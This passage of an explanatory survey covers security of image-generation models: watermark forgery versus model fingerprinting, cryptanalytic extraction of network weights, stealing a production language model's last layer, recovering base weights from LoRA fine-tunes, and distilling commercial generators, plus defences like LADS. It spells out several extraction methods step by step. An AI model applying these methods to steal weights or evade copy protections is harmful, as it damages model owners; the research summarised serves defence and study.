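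To get a usable fingerprint, Teng and colleagues deliberately leave the range of noise that models see in training. Their method, FingerInv, starts from a picture of a QR code and builds a noisy version of it for every step. It mixes in noise that doesn't follow a bell curve, and adjusts each array by minimising

$$\frac{T-t}{T}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t)-\tilde\epsilon_t\big\|_2^2-\delta\,\frac{t-1}{T}\,\big\|\nabla x_t\big\|_1$$

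Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $\tilde\epsilon_t$ is the noise in it, and $\delta$ is a fixed weight. The first term keeps the noise easy for the owner's network to predict, and dominates when the picture is nearly clean. The second rewards abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which make the noise harder to predict, and dominates when the picture is noisy. The arrays therefore range from a region where the network predicts the noise well to one where it fails, in ways that differ between networks.

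The resulting fingerprints produced a readable QR code only on the right model, both in tests with the four pixel models and in tests with three text-to-image models. They even distinguished pairs of the nearly identical face models from Kadkhodaie and colleagues. But to check a suspect model, the owner has to supply noise at every denoising step, which ordinary services don't allow.

*Lossless Copyright Protection via Intrinsic Model Fingerprinting* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TrajPrint, which needs only one initial noise array. The owner hides a 48-bit message in a picture's pixels and inverts the picture with DDIM. Even the owner's own model, run forwards from the recovered noise, doesn't reproduce the picture accurately enough to preserve the message. So the owner adjusts the noise over 200 rounds until the model reproduces both the picture and the message, with a penalty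 for moving far from the recovered noise.

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this with 20 pictures on five models: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, SDXL, DeciDiffusion and PixArt-α. They also tried starting the adjustment from random noise. The table gives the range of average results. Guessing would get 50% of bits right.

| Starting point for the adjustment | Bits right on the owner's model | Bits right on the other models |
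|---|---|---|
| Noise from inversion (TrajPrint) | 97.8–99.8% | 52.5–59.4% |
| Random noise | 86.2–93.7% | 65.8–76.5% |

Starting the search from random noise made the fingerprint less specific to one model. Chen, Wang and colleagues think this happens because the search finds patterns that trigger the hidden message on almost any model. When the search starts from inverted noise and stays close to that noise, the result depends much more on how one particular model turns noise into a picture.

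### How both can be true

The contrast is sharpest for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. Müller and colleagues forged Gaussian Shading marks between these two models with nearly all message bits intact, while a TrajPrint fingerprint made for one model yields only 58% or 59% correct bits on the other. Both results can hold because forging the mark requires much less agreement between the models than recovering the fingerprint does.

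A watermark can carry over between two models that roughly agree on ordinary inputs, but an owner can identify a model by finding just one input on which it behaves differently from the others. In the two-number example, the private model and the proxy turn the noise $(1,-1)$ into $(2,-0.5)$ and $(1.5,-0.8)$, which have the same signs. To tell the models apart, an owner can choose the noise $(0,10)$, which would practically never occur by chance. The private model turns it into $(0,5)$ and the proxy turns it into $(0,8)$. FingerInv uses unusual inputs in a similar way.

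The two tests also tolerate different amounts of error. Gaussian Shading's majority vote can recover the message even if over a third of the signs are wrong. TrajPrint's message is a faint pattern in the pixels, and a model must reproduce the picture quite precisely to preserve it. The owner's model failed to do this before the adjustment, so failure on another model doesn't show that the two models match noise to pictures in very different ways.

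Precision doesn't fully explain why the other models often turned TrajPrint's noise into chaotic or collapsed pictures rather than slightly different versions of the right one. The models disagreed more than the CIFAR-10 tests would suggest. The noise may be part of the reason, because TrajPrint keeps it close to noise from inversion, which carries a faint imprint of the picture. The five models also had different training data, and some had different autoencoders.

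Fingerprints are least useful for distinguishing a fine-tuned model from its public original, because their designers want them to survive fine-tuning. After two common kinds of fine-tuning, TrajPrint still recovered about 92–96% of the bits. If an owner privately fine-tunes a public model, the original would therefore probably match the fine-tuned model's fingerprint, and it can also serve as a proxy for forgery.

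Owners also can't simply make their watermarks as specific as fingerprints, because a watermark detector has to work even after the picture has been edited. In a fingerprint test, the owner chooses the noise and sees the picture exactly as the model produced it.

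## Can outputs or inversions reveal the weights?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published attack that recovers a diffusion model's weights from its pictures or from inversions. By querying models, researchers have recovered all the weights of much smaller networks and one layer of some commercial language models. Those attacks need more precise outputs and more control over the inputs than an image service normally gives. Researchers have also rebuilt an image model's original weights, but from published fine-tuned versions of it rather than from its pictures.

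### Different weights, same function

Outputs alone can't single out the weights that the owner stores, because many other sets of weights give the same output for every input. A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show this:

$$f(x)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4-x)$$

The owner could store the two neurons in the opposite order. The owner could also double the numbers inside the first neuron and halve the number in front of it, because doubling the input of ReLU doubles its output. With both changes, the formula becomes

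$$f(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4-x)+1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2)$$

Reordering a layer's neurons or rescaling weights in compensating ways changes the stored numbers but not the model's outputs, so no query can distinguish these versions. A layer with 64 neurons has about $10^{89}$ possible orders, and rescaling adds infinitely many more versions.

Many diffusion models replace ReLU with smooth functions such as SiLU, which don't allow this rescaling. Reordering still works, and attention layers usually allow other changes. These layers multiply pairs of weight matrices, so the owner can alter one matrix and adjust the other to cancel the change.

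A realistic attacker therefore looks for an equivalent set of weights. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, count an extraction as successful if the copy gives the same raw output as the original for every possible input.

### Reading weights from a network's kinks

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, showed how to recover such a set for ReLU networks with any number of layers. The output of a ReLU network changes at a constant rate until some neuron switches on or off, which produces a kink. Suppose an attacker knows that the example network consists of two ReLU neurons but doesn't know its numbers. She tries eight inputs:

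| $x$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)$ | 10 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

The slope is −2 up to $x=1$, then 1 up to $x=4$, and 3 after that, so the kinks are at 1 and 4. To measure how sharp a kink is, she compares the output there with the outputs a distance $\varepsilon$ to either side:

$$\frac{f(x+\varepsilon)+f(x-\varepsilon)-2f(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

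With $\varepsilon=1$, this gives 3 at the first kink, 2 at the second and 0 on the straight stretches. The 3 and the 2 are the two neurons' coefficients.

She still doesn't know on which side of its kink each neuron is active, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ bend by the same amount. She can tell from the slope at the far left, which would be −3 if only the first neuron were active there, −5 if both were and 0 if neither was. The slope is −2, so only the second neuron is active there. She has now recovered the function, and the order and scale of the neurons don't matter.

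In a larger network, the attacker measures each kink in many directions and solves linear equations for the neuron's weights. Kinks that belong to the same neuron produce matching solutions, so she can group them. Once she has a whole layer, she can calculate its effect and treat the next layer as if it were the first.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted a 100,000-parameter network that recognises handwritten digits in less than an hour, using about three million queries. On any input, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003. But the time needed to work out the side on which each neuron is active grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) presents a much faster method and applies it to an image classifier with about 1.2 million parameters.

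Later attacks need less information. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reports recovering nearly a million parameters from a classifier that returned only labels. The attack uses the shape of the boundaries where the label changes. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions whether the running time of such attacks grows as slowly as earlier work suggested. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends extraction to PReLU, a relative of ReLU, and to services that return only the highest few probabilities.

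Until recently, nearly all these attacks relied on the attacker knowing how many layers the network had and how many neurons were in each. Shen and colleagues removed that requirement by trying one layer width after another. If the guess is too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end in a run of zeros, one for each neuron that doesn't exist. The method found the right architecture for every network they tested. The largest they describe in detail has about 55,000 parameters, and the faster version of the attack took 44 minutes and about eight million queries.

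Other work covers parts closer to those of a modern image generator. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers convolutional networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) covers a building block of many transformers, and also describes research on SiLU and similar smooth functions. But the GLU attack works on an isolated block, while a customer can query only the whole model.

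Size and precision still seriously limit the fast query-based attacks, which typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and work only on fairly small or simple networks, according to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026). Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 has about 17,000 times as many parameters as the 1.2-million-parameter classifier.

### One layer of a commercial language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, avoided the size problem by targeting only the last layer. This layer turns $h$ hidden numbers into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is far larger than $h$, which is typically in the thousands. GPT-4's vocabulary, for example, has about 100,000 tokens.

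Every list of scores is the last layer's matrix $W$ multiplied by a list of $h$ numbers. If $h$ were 2, all the lists would lie on one flat plane, however many scores each contained. An attacker who collects more than $h$ lists can therefore work out $h$ by checking how many of them are independent. The same calculation gives the matrix itself in the form

$$\widetilde W=W\,G$$

where $G$ is an unknown $h\times h$ matrix. The attacker can't eliminate $G$ by collecting more scores, because a change in the earlier layers could cancel it.

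Commercial services didn't return full lists of scores. OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues pushed four tokens at a time into the top five and compared them with the same fifth token each time, until they had the whole list of scores.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the hidden sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed. They did not extract the full last layer of either version, but estimated that it would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

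Companies often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits. This could in principle help an attacker, because most choices of $G$ would produce values that don't fit the storage format. But finding a $G$ that does fit is NP-hard in general, meaning nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues also saw "no obvious methodology" for extending their attack beyond one layer.

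The attack doesn't carry over directly to pictures, because it needs a last layer with more outputs than inputs. The last layer of Stable Diffusion's decoder calculates only three colour values per pixel from 128 channels. Counting independent pictures would not reveal the size of the latent either, even though a whole picture contains many more numbers than its latent, because the decoder is nonlinear and its pictures lie on a curved surface.

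### What an image service withholds

*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) describes how customers of a commercial service usually send prompts and get back pictures, but no weights or intermediate latents. An attacker with only this access lacks most of what the kink method needs.

Customers usually have little control over the input. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, write the service as $x=G(q,\epsilon)$, where the customer chooses the prompt $q$ and the provider chooses the noise $\epsilon$. In their proposed design, the noise depends on a secret key. Even customers who can set the seed can't change the noise gradually, because changing the seed by 1 gives completely different noise. Customers can't change a prompt by a tiny amount either.

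The private network also runs many times before the customer sees anything. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) used 28 steps for the public model FLUX.1-dev and internal defaults for the OpenAI and Midjourney models. The finished picture combines the effects of all those runs and of the decoder. An attacker never sees the output of a single run, so she can't remove the first layer and continue with the second.

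Standard image files round each colour value to one of 256 levels, which hides small changes. In the two-neuron example, the outputs at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are 6.2, 6 and 6.1. If the service rounded them to whole numbers, all three would be 6 and the kink would disappear. Testing inputs that are further apart would make it visible again, but in a large network there would be many other kinks between those inputs. A picture gives the attacker millions of values per query, and *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) investigates how outputs with several values can help extract ReLU networks. But each value is still rounded, and networks that use SiLU have no sharp kinks to find.

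An inversion service could remove several of these obstacles, especially if it used only one step. Suppose an attacker chooses the latent $z_0$ and gets back

$$\hat z_T=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_0,0,c)$$

If she knows the noise schedule, she can solve for the last term, which is the network's raw output for an input she chose. One-step inversion is a realistic choice, since Yang, Fang and colleagues found that one can recover Gaussian Shading's watermark very well with it. An owner who returned the full noise array with high precision would give outsiders nearly direct access to the network. Even then, no known attack could recover the weights of a network with billions of parameters, attention layers and smooth functions. Recovering the function from a complete, exact inverse is a separate problem and doesn't require finding the weights.

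Nobody has published a practical way to work backwards from a model's pictures to its weights. That is a bigger obstacle than the amount of data an attacker would need. An uncompressed 1024 × 1024 picture takes up about three megabytes, so it would take about 13,000 pictures to match MAI-Image-2.6's 40 gigabytes of weights. This is a lower limit, because pictures contain a lot of repeated information.

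The 2024 survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* sorts attacks on diffusion models into hidden backdoors, misleading inputs, and tests of whether a picture was in the training data, and doesn't include weight extraction. Extraction could still be possible even though no attack has been published, but distillation is easier for someone who only wants a model that behaves similarly.

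### Published fine-tunes can expose the base model

Releasing several fine-tuned versions of a private model can reveal its original weights. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, demonstrated this with a method called Spectral DeTuning. It applies to models fine-tuned with LoRA, a popular technique that leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

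$$W_i'=W+B_iA_i$$

The attacker sees the combined matrices $W_i'$ of several fine-tuned models, but not $W$, $B_i$ or $A_i$. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, $B_i$ might have only 32 columns and $A_i$ only 32 rows. The product $B_iA_i$ has a rank of at most 32, so all its rows are weighted sums of the same 32 rows.

Several versions help because they all share the same $W$. An attacker with one fine-tuned matrix has a million known numbers, but $W$, $B_1$ and $A_1$ together contain 1,064,000 unknown ones. With five versions, the attacker has five million known numbers and only 1,320,000 unknowns. This explains why five versions might be enough when one is not, although it doesn't prove that there is only one solution.

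Spectral DeTuning finds the shared matrix by repeated correction:

1. Take the average of the fine-tuned matrices as a first guess at $W$.
2. Subtract the guess from each fine-tuned matrix, and find the low-rank matrix closest to each difference.
3. Subtract those low-rank matrices from the fine-tuned ones, and average the results to get a better guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

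The attacker needs no training data and never has to run the model. Horwitz and colleagues tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using five fine-tuned versions shared on CivitAI. They could check the result because the original weights were public. The table gives averages over ten random selections of five versions. Weight error is the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, averaged over layers. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, so lower is better.

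| Weights compared with the original | Weight error | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | −6.9 | 0.514 |
| Average of five | −7.5 | 0.482 |
| Spectral DeTuning | −17.8 | 0.009 |

The typical error was about 20 billion times smaller than with simple averaging, and the recovered model made almost the same pictures as the original. Horwitz and colleagues also recovered the weights of Mistral 7B, a language model, using eight fine-tuned versions in one test and twelve in another. Every fine-tuned version keeps the order and scale of the base model's neurons, so symmetries don't prevent the attacker from recovering the owner's actual weights, apart from tiny errors.

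The attack fails if the owner publishes only pictures, or only the small matrices $B_i$ and $A_i$, which don't contain $W$. Horwitz and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely, as probably the hardest case. The risk therefore applies only to owners who keep a base model private but release several complete versions made with LoRA. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence against the attack.

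No direct follow-up appears to recover base weights from fewer fine-tuned versions or from fully fine-tuned ones. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024), the same research group estimated the number of training images from a fine-tuned model's LoRA weights. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) attacks a different kind of release, in which the owner publishes some layers of a language model in disguised form. Recovering the original layers of Llama-2-13B took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and the attack cost no more than $0.22 for any tested model.

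*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) uses weight symmetries to defend language models that several participants run together, each holding some of the layers. The system keeps changing the weights in ways that cancel out across neighbouring parts, so the model's outputs stay the same, but parts copied at different times don't fit together. In tests on a language model with a billion parameters, repairing such a mixture took at least 60% of the computing needed to train the model from scratch.

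Attackers can also target the hardware. *DeepSteal* (2021) describes how to recover some of an image classifier's weights with rowhammer, which exploits electrical interference between neighbouring memory cells. The attack requires access to the machine that runs the model, which an ordinary customer of an image service doesn't have.

### What pictures reveal about a model's design

A generator's pictures can provide clues to how developers built and trained it, but they don't reveal its weights. Asnani, Yin and colleagues called inferring these details "model parsing" in *Reverse Engineering of Generative Models* (2021). Unlike the fingerprint tests that check for one particular model, model parsing is meant to describe a generator the investigator has never seen.

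Asnani and colleagues collected 1,000 pictures from each of 116 generators. They trained one network to pick out the faint pattern that a generator leaves in its pictures, and another to predict the generator's design from that pattern. The predictions covered 15 features of the architecture, such as the number of layers, and 10 types of training objective. Asnani and colleagues say they don't try to recover the weights, because there are too many to predict.

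The 116 generators did not include any diffusion models. *Tracing Hyperparameter Dependencies for Model Parsing via Learnable Graph Pooling Network* (Guo, Asnani and colleagues, 2023) added several, and covered 140 generators and 37 features in total. Its method also learns which features tend to occur together. For example, a network with more layers usually has more parameters. Each test used generators that were left out of training.

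| Method | Training objectives: accuracy | Yes-or-no architecture features: accuracy | Numerical features: average error on a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard image network (ResNet-50) | 77.7% | 69.0% | 0.163 |
| Asnani and colleagues | 78.9% | 70.8% | 0.139 |
| Guo and colleagues | 83.3% | 77.5% | 0.120 |

These results are better than guesses made without the pictures, but they are far from a full description of a generator's design. Many of the answers are yes or no, and a feature that most generators share is easy to guess. Guo and colleagues suspect that including diffusion models made the architecture easier to predict because those models have similar designs. Their method also can't identify a feature that isn't on its list.

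Current private models would be a much harder test. The largest generator in the original collection had 267 million parameters, about one 75th as many as MAI-Image-2.6. Guo and colleagues leave open how well their method works on generators outside their collection. Even a perfect prediction would give an outsider only the network's design, and they would still have to train its weights.

### Extracting training images is a different leak

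Diffusion models sometimes memorise training pictures, and attackers can recover them. Early attacks generated many pictures and picked out the likely copies. *MGE* (2026) describes a more direct method. It uses the model's reconstruction errors to estimate whether a picture was in the training set, and steers generation towards pictures that probably were.

A recovered photograph can be a serious breach of privacy or copyright, but it doesn't reveal any particular weight. The network may have stored the photograph across many weights, and another network with different weights could have memorised it too. In *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024), the attacker already has the weights of both a fine-tuned model and its base model, and uses them to recover pictures used for the fine-tuning.

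A model's training pictures can still help someone copy its behaviour. *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) studies "model extraction", or training such a copy, on an older type of image generator. About 50,000 queries gave acceptable results, and the copy was more faithful when the attacker also had some of the original training data.

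## Can someone who only samples a model train a working copy?

Someone who collects enough of a model's pictures can train another model to imitate it, without its weights or the noise each picture was generated from. Researchers have trained open models on pictures from a closed OpenAI generator, and one of those models nearly matched it on tests of particular skills. Nobody has shown that such a copy matches the original in every respect. Three defences from 2026 are meant to make a service's pictures less useful for training, but a determined copier has ways around each of them.

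### Training on prompts and pictures

A copier sends prompts to the service and saves the pictures that come back. If the copy is a diffusion model, the copier then trains it in the usual way, by minimising

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathcal E(x_i)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;t,\;c_i\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a collected picture, $c_i$ is its encoded prompt, $\mathcal E$ is the copier's own encoder and $\theta$ is the copy's weights. The copier draws new noise $\epsilon$ and a new step number $t$ each time they train on a picture. The formula doesn't include the service's initial noise, so the copier doesn't need seeds or inversion, unlike someone who trains on noise-image pairs.

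A copy trained only on samples may turn the same noise into the same picture as the original, even though this training doesn't require it to. This largely happened when Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained one model on another's pictures. Such a copy might therefore also work as a proxy model for forging the owner's watermark.

Copiers usually start from an open model instead of training one from scratch. *RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who does this and can send unlimited queries. Her open model can already generate most objects, so she only has to train it to reproduce what the service does differently, which takes little compute with LoRA. Starting from an open model also makes copying experiments harder to interpret, because the open model could already do much of what the finished copy can do.

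### A faithful copy or a good one

A copier may want a model that behaves like the original, mistakes included, or may only want one that makes equally good pictures. *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks* calls these aims fidelity and accuracy. Researchers measure fidelity by comparing the copy's pictures with the original model's, and accuracy by comparing them with real pictures like those the original learned from.

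Diao and colleagues measured both with EDM2, a family of public diffusion models that generate pictures of the object classes in ImageNet, a standard photo collection. They trained a copy with 31 million parameters on a million pictures from EDM2-Large, which has 777 million, and another on a million pictures from EDM2-XS, which has 125 million. The copy of EDM2-Large had an FID of 8.50 against real photographs and 4.53 against the original's pictures. The copy of EDM2-XS scored 9.39 and 2.80. The EDM2-XS copy was therefore more faithful to its original but less accurate, partly because EDM2-XS itself makes less realistic pictures.

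The originals scored 2.06 and 3.53 against real photographs, much better than their copies. But a network with 1/25 of the parameters was unlikely to match EDM2-Large, so the gap doesn't show how good a full-sized copy would be. The copies also had an advantage, because they used the same basic design as the originals, which an outsider would have to guess.

A competitor mostly needs accuracy, because customers pay for good pictures and don't care whether the original model would have made the same ones. Fidelity matters more to someone who wants the copy to stand in for the original, for example to forge its watermark.

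### Open models trained on GPT-4o's pictures

The best evidence about commercial systems comes from two groups that collected pictures from GPT-4o's image generator, whose architecture OpenAI has not disclosed. In *ShareGPT-4o-Image*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) gathered 91,000 examples, about half of them generated from prompts and half edits of existing pictures. They used these to train all the weights of Janus-Pro, an open model with seven billion parameters. Training took six hours on a machine with eight GPUs. Janus-Pro is autoregressive, so this wasn't distillation into a diffusion model, but a copier would collect the same data for that.

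The resulting model, Janus-4o, scored 0.80 on GenEval, up from Janus-Pro's 0.76. GenEval automatically tests whether a picture contains the objects, numbers, colours and positions in the prompt. Janus-4o also learned to edit pictures, which Janus-Pro could not do. It scored 3.26 on one editing test, slightly above the 3.17 scored by two open editors that were each trained on at least a million examples. A single evaluator compared Janus-4o with Janus-Pro on 52 prompts from Twitter, preferring Janus-4o for 52% of them and Janus-Pro for 21%, with ties on the rest. Chen and colleagues did not run GPT-4o on the same tests, so their results don't show how close Janus-4o came to GPT-4o.

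Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *Echo-4o*. They collected about 179,000 examples in areas where ordinary photographs are little help: surreal scenes, pictures that combine several reference images, and prompts with unusual combinations of objects. They trained Bagel, an open model that generates pictures by flow matching, on these examples and called the result Echo-4o.

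| Test | Bagel before training | Echo-4o | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GenEval++ (harder prompts) | 0.371 | 0.679 | 0.739 |
| Imagine-Bench (surreal scenes, out of 10) | 6.20 | 7.80 | 8.56 |
| OmniContext (several reference images, out of 10) | 5.55 | 8.09 | 8.75 |

On the last three tests, the training closed between 68% and 84% of the gap to GPT-4o. That is a lot for 179,000 pictures, but GenEval++ and Imagine-Bench favour Echo-4o because Ye and colleagues devised both tests, which use the same kinds of prompt as the training data. The OmniContext result is more convincing because another group designed that test. All three tests measure only skills that the data was meant to teach. The data did not cover editing, for instance, which GPT-4o can also do.

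Echo-4o is also not a faithful copy. It beat GPT-4o's score of 0.84 on GenEval. On GenEval++ prompts that specify colours and positions, it scored 0.775 to GPT-4o's 0.625, but on plain counting it fell from Bagel's 0.600 to 0.575. It could outscore GPT-4o partly because Ye and colleagues corrected the captions in the training data. If GPT-4o drew three watches when the prompt asked for four, they changed the prompt to three, so the captions matched the images more accurately than GPT-4o had followed the original prompts.

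The choice of prompts seems to matter a lot. Ye and colleagues raised Bagel's GenEval score from 0.820 to 0.895 by training it on their own dataset, but only to 0.838 by training it on ShareGPT-4o-Image. They suggest that many of the ShareGPT-4o-Image prompts described ordinary photographs, so Bagel learned little from the pictures that it hadn't already learned from real ones. Their own dataset was also about twice as large, which may explain part of the difference.

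### What the pictures cost

A company can afford to collect pictures on this scale. *Pico-Banana-400K* (Qian, Bocek-Rivele and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that Apple researchers built with Nano-Banana, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. They spent about $100,000 on 386,000 editing examples, or roughly 26 cents each. At that price, the million pictures in the EDM2 experiment would cost about $260,000.

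Qian and colleagues at Apple had another Google model grade every edit, and they tried a failed edit up to three times. Nano Banana succeeded at 93% of strong changes to artistic style but only 59% of requests to move an object. Someone who trains a model only on the successful edits gives it better examples than the mix of successes and failures that customers get, much as Echo-4o was trained on corrected captions. Qian and colleagues published the data but did not train a copy. *Banana100* (2026) mentions other large datasets that researchers have made from Nano Banana and its successor, Nano Banana Pro.

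Models with similar scores on common tests can still differ widely on others. *GRADE* (2026) tests edits that require knowledge of academic subjects. Nano Banana Pro got 46.2% of them right, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 got 24.7% and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 got 16.0%, although the three perform about equally well on earlier benchmarks. The best open model got 2.7%. A copy that equals GPT-4o on GenEval might likewise be far behind it elsewhere, but these results don't measure how well distillation works, because the open models tested were not known copies of closed ones.

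### The copies in the defence experiments

Researchers who test defences against copying also train undefended copies for comparison, and some of these are poor. Wang and colleagues collected 500 pictures in each of four subject areas from each of four public models, and used them to train LoRA add-ons for SSD-1B, an open model. They scored the results with QAlign, an automatic rating of picture quality with a top score of 5. In 15 of the 16 cases, SSD-1B scored lower after training than before. When it was trained on pictures of animal faces from PixArt-Σ, for example, its score fell from 4.63 to 3.10.

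One of the four copied models was SSD-1B itself. Training SSD-1B on its own pictures of animal faces lowered its score from 4.63 to 3.02. Those pictures can't have been much worse than what it already made, so the training must have caused most of the drop. Two passes through five hundred pictures were evidently a poor way to train it. A copier who got such a result would go back to the original SSD-1B, and these copies are weak evidence of what a competent copier could achieve with the same access.

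In *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested only whether artists' styles could be copied. They taught Stable Diffusion 1.5 the styles of 28 artists, using four to six paintings for each, and treated the resulting models as private. Their copier started from the public Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained on the private models' pictures. The copies scored 0.830 on average on a measure of style similarity where 1 means identical. In one test, a comparable copy needed only ten pictures per artist. This is strong evidence that a style is easy to copy, but the copier already had everything else in the private model.

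### A generator that nobody can copy from samples

Distillation can't work on every generator. Suppose a generator draws a random 256-bit number, signs it with the owner's secret key, and prints both as a picture such as a QR code. Anyone can check the signature with the owner's public key. The generator is a short program that runs almost instantly.

A copier who has collected a million of these pictures still can't make a valid one with a new number, because she would have to forge the owner's signature. The best copy she can train repeats the million pictures she has. The original would practically never repeat a number, so anyone could soon tell the two apart. A neural network can do the same calculation as the original, since its units can act as logic gates. So if the signature scheme is secure, some networks can't be copied from samples, even though anyone can sample them.

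Unlike the hardness theorem for inversion that Arabi and colleagues cite, this argument separates the owner from outsiders, because only people without the key fail. But this case doesn't show how hard ordinary image generators are to copy. A company trains its generator on example pictures, which is evidence that a network can learn that sort of distribution from examples, though most copiers will have far fewer examples than the company did.

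### Giving different accounts the same noise

A provider can limit how many pictures one account may request, so a copier may spread requests across many accounts. Diao and colleagues designed Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS) for this situation. It leaves the model unchanged and controls only the choice of initial noise.

In the simplest version, for a generator that takes no prompt, the noise depends on a secret key and on how many pictures the account has requested. Every account's first picture comes from the same noise array, its second from another shared array, and so on. A customer with one account still gets a new, independent picture each time and notices no difference, but someone using 50 accounts to copy the model gets the same series 50 times.

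To see what this costs the copier, let $\ell(\theta;x)$ be the error that a copy with weights $\theta$ makes on picture $x$. The copier can only minimise the average error on the collected pictures, $L(\theta)$, but cares about the average over everything the original could produce, $\mathcal E(\theta)$. For $n$ independent pictures, learning theory gives a limit on the difference that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

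$$\sup_\theta\big|L(\theta)-\mathcal E(\theta)\big|\le 2\,\mathfrak R_n+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$B$ is the largest possible error on one picture. $\mathfrak R_n$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well this family of models can fit patterns that arise by chance in $n$ examples. For many families it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and then so does the bound.

With $K$ accounts and $T$ queries each, an undefended service supplies $n=KT$ independent pictures, and the bound is of order $1/\sqrt{KT}$. Under LADS, picture number $t$ is the same for every account, so the copier's average becomes

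$$\frac1{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\theta;x_t)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\theta;x_t)$$

With only $T$ independent pictures, the bound is of order $1/\sqrt T$ and no longer depends on the number of accounts, $K$. This is $\sqrt K$ times larger than $1/\sqrt{KT}$, or about seven times larger for 50 accounts. Diao and colleagues point out that bounds of this kind are tight up to a constant. That tightness applies to the worst possible choice of $\theta$, so the weights that training finds may do better.

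Most services take prompts, and the same noise gives quite different pictures for "a dog" and "a ship". The full version of LADS therefore sorts prompts into buckets by meaning, and chooses the noise based on the bucket and how often the account has used it. Diao and colleagues prove a bound for this case too. Its main term is of order $1/\sqrt{NT}$, where $N$ is the number of buckets the copier's prompts fall into, and further terms account for differences between prompts in the same bucket. The main term is larger than $1/\sqrt{KT}$ only if the prompts fall into fewer buckets than the copier has accounts. So the theorem helps against copiers who want one narrow skill, but guarantees little protection against someone who wants to copy a general-purpose model.

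### The EDM2 test of linked noise

For the experiment, Diao and colleagues split a million requests among 50 accounts and put four randomly chosen ImageNet classes in each bucket. They also weakened the link between accounts in two ways. The noise was a mixture,

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\epsilon_{\text{shared}}+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon_{\text{fresh}}$$

which still follows the right bell curve because the two variances add up to 1. And a request went to its proper bucket only with probability $\beta$, to imitate mistakes in sorting. The table gives the copies' FID.

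| $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | Copy of EDM2-Large: against real pictures | Against the original's | Copy of EDM2-XS: against real pictures | Against the original's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 8.50 | 4.53 | 9.39 | 2.80 |
| 0.7 | 9.20 | 5.20 | 9.75 | 3.13 |
| 0.9 | 21.09 | 16.32 | 22.67 | 13.61 |
| 1 | 29.8 | 26.95 | 25.94 | 29.76 |

At full strength the defence ruined both copies by making them overfit. The copy of EDM2-Large had an error of 0.130 on its training pictures and 0.848 on new ones, compared with 0.301 and 0.340 without the defence. But at 0.7 the copies were almost as good as undefended ones. With $\beta=0.7$, two requests that belong in the same bucket both end up there only about half the time, and even then they share only part of their noise. Diao and colleagues raised the two settings together, so the results don't show whether accurate sorting or a high share of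 common noise matters more.

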